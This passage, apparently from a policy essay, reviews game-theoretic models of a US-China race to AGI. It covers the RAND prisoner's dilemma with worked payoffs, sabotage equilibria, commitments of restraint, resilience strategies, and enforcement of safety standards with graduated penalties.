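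Tan's other remedy is to make developers post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. The ideal amount is twice D. He admits nobody could pay that if D means global ruin, though smaller sums would still help. A regulator could require this of a company, but no authority can require it of the United States or China.

Tan's players cannot attack each other, but a country about to lose might rather bomb its rival's data centres than release an AI it doesn't trust. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) allows sabotage and finds that both countries choose it, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable. Shared dangers, such as losing control of the AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

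### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model whether two countries would start racing. Each chooses between a cautious programme and a hurried one. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the second receives B. If either hurries, both lose c. If only one hurries, the cautious country finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

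Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Shared cost | Its own choice | If the other is cautious | If the other hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cautious | 60 | 26 |
| 10 | Hurried | 74 | 50 |
| 30 | Cautious | 60 | 6 |
| 30 | Hurried | 54 | 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, hurrying is better whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 50, though both could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, a country facing a cautious rival does better by staying cautious, so mutual caution can last, but so can mutual hurry. The change comes where

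(0.5 − x)(A − B) = c

which is 24 in this example.

Tan's model and the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues largely agree, although they seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether a larger disaster restrains a race. In both, the size of the disaster makes no difference to a country whose rival is already racing. Tan's model starts when the rival is already racing, while the RAND model also covers the time before that.

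A repeated version brings in the approaching deadline. In each round there is a chance a that AGI arrives, and until then the countries earn ordinary profits from AI. If each picks one approach and keeps to it, mutual caution lasts as long as

((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) × a / (1 − a) < g

where g is how much more a country earns each round by staying cautious alongside a cautious rival than by hurrying alone. With c at 10 and g at 1, caution lasts only while AGI has less than a one in 15 chance of arriving in each round. Two governments could therefore cooperate for years and then stop because both had come to think AGI was close. They do better if each can punish the other by hurrying from then on, but only if each can detect cheating.

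Abraham and colleagues list assumptions that could change these results if they are wrong. In their model, both countries face the same payoffs and agree about the risks, hurrying always raises the danger, and AGI is sure to arrive. They point out that the second country might benefit from the first one's work, and that minor accidents might provoke a public backlash that slows down whoever hurried. The assumption of agreement seems the most doubtful. If one government thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, the first will hurry, and then the second will too.

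### Promising not to use the advantage

A country that is ahead could try to persuade its rivals that they don't need to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. This is a version of the commitment problem, and Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that AI makes worse.

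The first is that power would shift, so a penalty that would hurt the United States today might mean little to it once it dominated the world. To deter an aggressive American government from breaking a promise, the penalty would have to outweigh the value that government placed on domination, and foreign disapproval is unlikely to do so. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't help, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

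Intentions could also shift. A president who sincerely promised restraint might be out of office by the time the AI was ready, or might change his mind once domination was possible.

Some of the stronger guarantees that Patell and Guest discuss are very ambitious. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Delaney also suggests AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments. This would be a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has the weights can easily remove the refusals. Rivals would also have to believe that there was no secret model without these refusals.

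More modest measures include giving Congress a larger say over first strikes and more oversight of secret weapons programmes. These can backfire, since new rules for AI-designed weapons might lead a rival to expect such weapons soon, which would raise b in the two-year example.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure what to expect. A rival might doubt that AI could bring domination, that the United States would get that far, or that it would use its power to dominate. If the rival gives each of these a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, the chance of all three is 0.7³, or 34 per cent. That is just above the 30 per cent at which the watcher attacks if it is sure that time is running out. If a promise of restraint persuades the rival to lower only the last figure to 60 per cent, the chance of all three falls to 29 per cent and the rival no longer attacks.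 The promise also needs to hold only until the rival catches up. Delaney adds that subjugating China might cost the United States more in lost trade and diverted resources than it gained, which would make restraint easier to believe.

An American promise not to misuse superintelligence won't reassure a government that fears the AI itself, because the promise offers no protection if Americans can't control the AI.

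### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States better able to withstand whatever happens, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter the military uses of a rival's AI. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

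Resilience makes an attack less likely. A rival has less reason to attack data centres if it expects the industry to recover quickly, or if it can cope with the other country's AI. If countermeasures cut the harm in the two-year example from 100 units to 60, a watcher convinced that the point was about to pass would need to be 50 per cent sure of the danger before attacking, instead of 30 per cent.

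Mazarr proposes combining resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. Each government would naturally want to hide its own projects and learn about the other's, but if both hid successfully, neither would know enough to feel safe. Delaney observes that people who want the threat of sabotage to work should recommend the opposite, including cybersecurity loose enough for rivals to see what a project is doing.

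### Rules and penalties

Brundage calls for baseline safety standards, ways to verify that countries follow them, and incentives to comply. Such a system would need penalties that rise with the offence, which would give governments options between protesting and bombing. A coalition might begin by withholding technical help, then cut off chips and trade, and threaten force only if a project seemed about to endanger everyone.

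Verification is difficult because military and civilian AI are often the same thing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for RAND, suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would help tell the two apart. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. The cartel would mainly ease the fear of a surprise attack, since it would not limit how powerful anyone's AI could become.

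Restraint, resilience and rules would each do different things about a country that went ahead regardless.

| Approach | Against a nuclear-armed country | Against a weak country |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | May remove its reason to hurry, but cannot stop it | The same, though it may fear domination more |
| Resilience | Limits what it can do with its AI, but not what an uncontrolled AI would do | The same, with a better chance of success |
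| Standards with penalties | Loss of chips, trade and the other side's restraint | All of these, and a believable threat of force |

Only the last approach includes a way to compel countries, and it would not work equally on all of them. A coalition would be very unlikely to bomb a data centre in China or the United States, which have the most advanced projects, so the final penalty would apply mainly to countries where it is least needed.

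If the great powers kept building AI that they forbade to everyone else, the rules would look to weaker states like a way of protecting a monopoly. Some governments might refuse inspections, seek protection from a nuclear-armed state, or decide that they needed a bomb before they built a data centre. Enforcement would then weaken the rules and encourage nuclear proliferation.

Unequal rules can still last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only five states to have nuclear weapons, yet North Korea is the only member to have left. But most countries have little use for a bomb, whereas nearly all want advanced AI for their economies. A coalition would probably have to offer safe access to AI in return for other countries accepting its limits, and its strongest members would have to accept the same inspections as everyone else.

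### Whether partial enforcement is worth having

Rules that bind only some countries still reduce the number of projects that could go wrong. Suppose that two great-power projects each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a global disaster and eight smaller ones each have a 1 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 25 per cent. Stopping all eight smaller projects reduces it to 19 per cent, which is worthwhile but leaves most of the danger. If the smaller projects also had a 10 per cent chance each, perhaps because their developers were careless, stopping them would reduce the total from 65 per cent to 19.

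If there were fewer other AI projects, Washington and Beijing would also find it easier to slow down together, because neither would fear that a third country might overtake them both. Inspectors could develop their methods on smaller projects before anyone relied on those methods for the largest ones.

These benefits would be easy to lose. Bombing a weak country's data centre might kill people over a project that posed little risk, and could drive other projects into hiding. Partial enforcement is therefore easiest to defend when it relies on chip controls, trade restrictions and inspections, which can also put some pressure on a great power.

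The United States and China could penalise each other for cheating without using force, because each could speed up its own programme in response. That threat should work while both expect the race to last for years, but it would do little to deter a government that expected to finish in three months.
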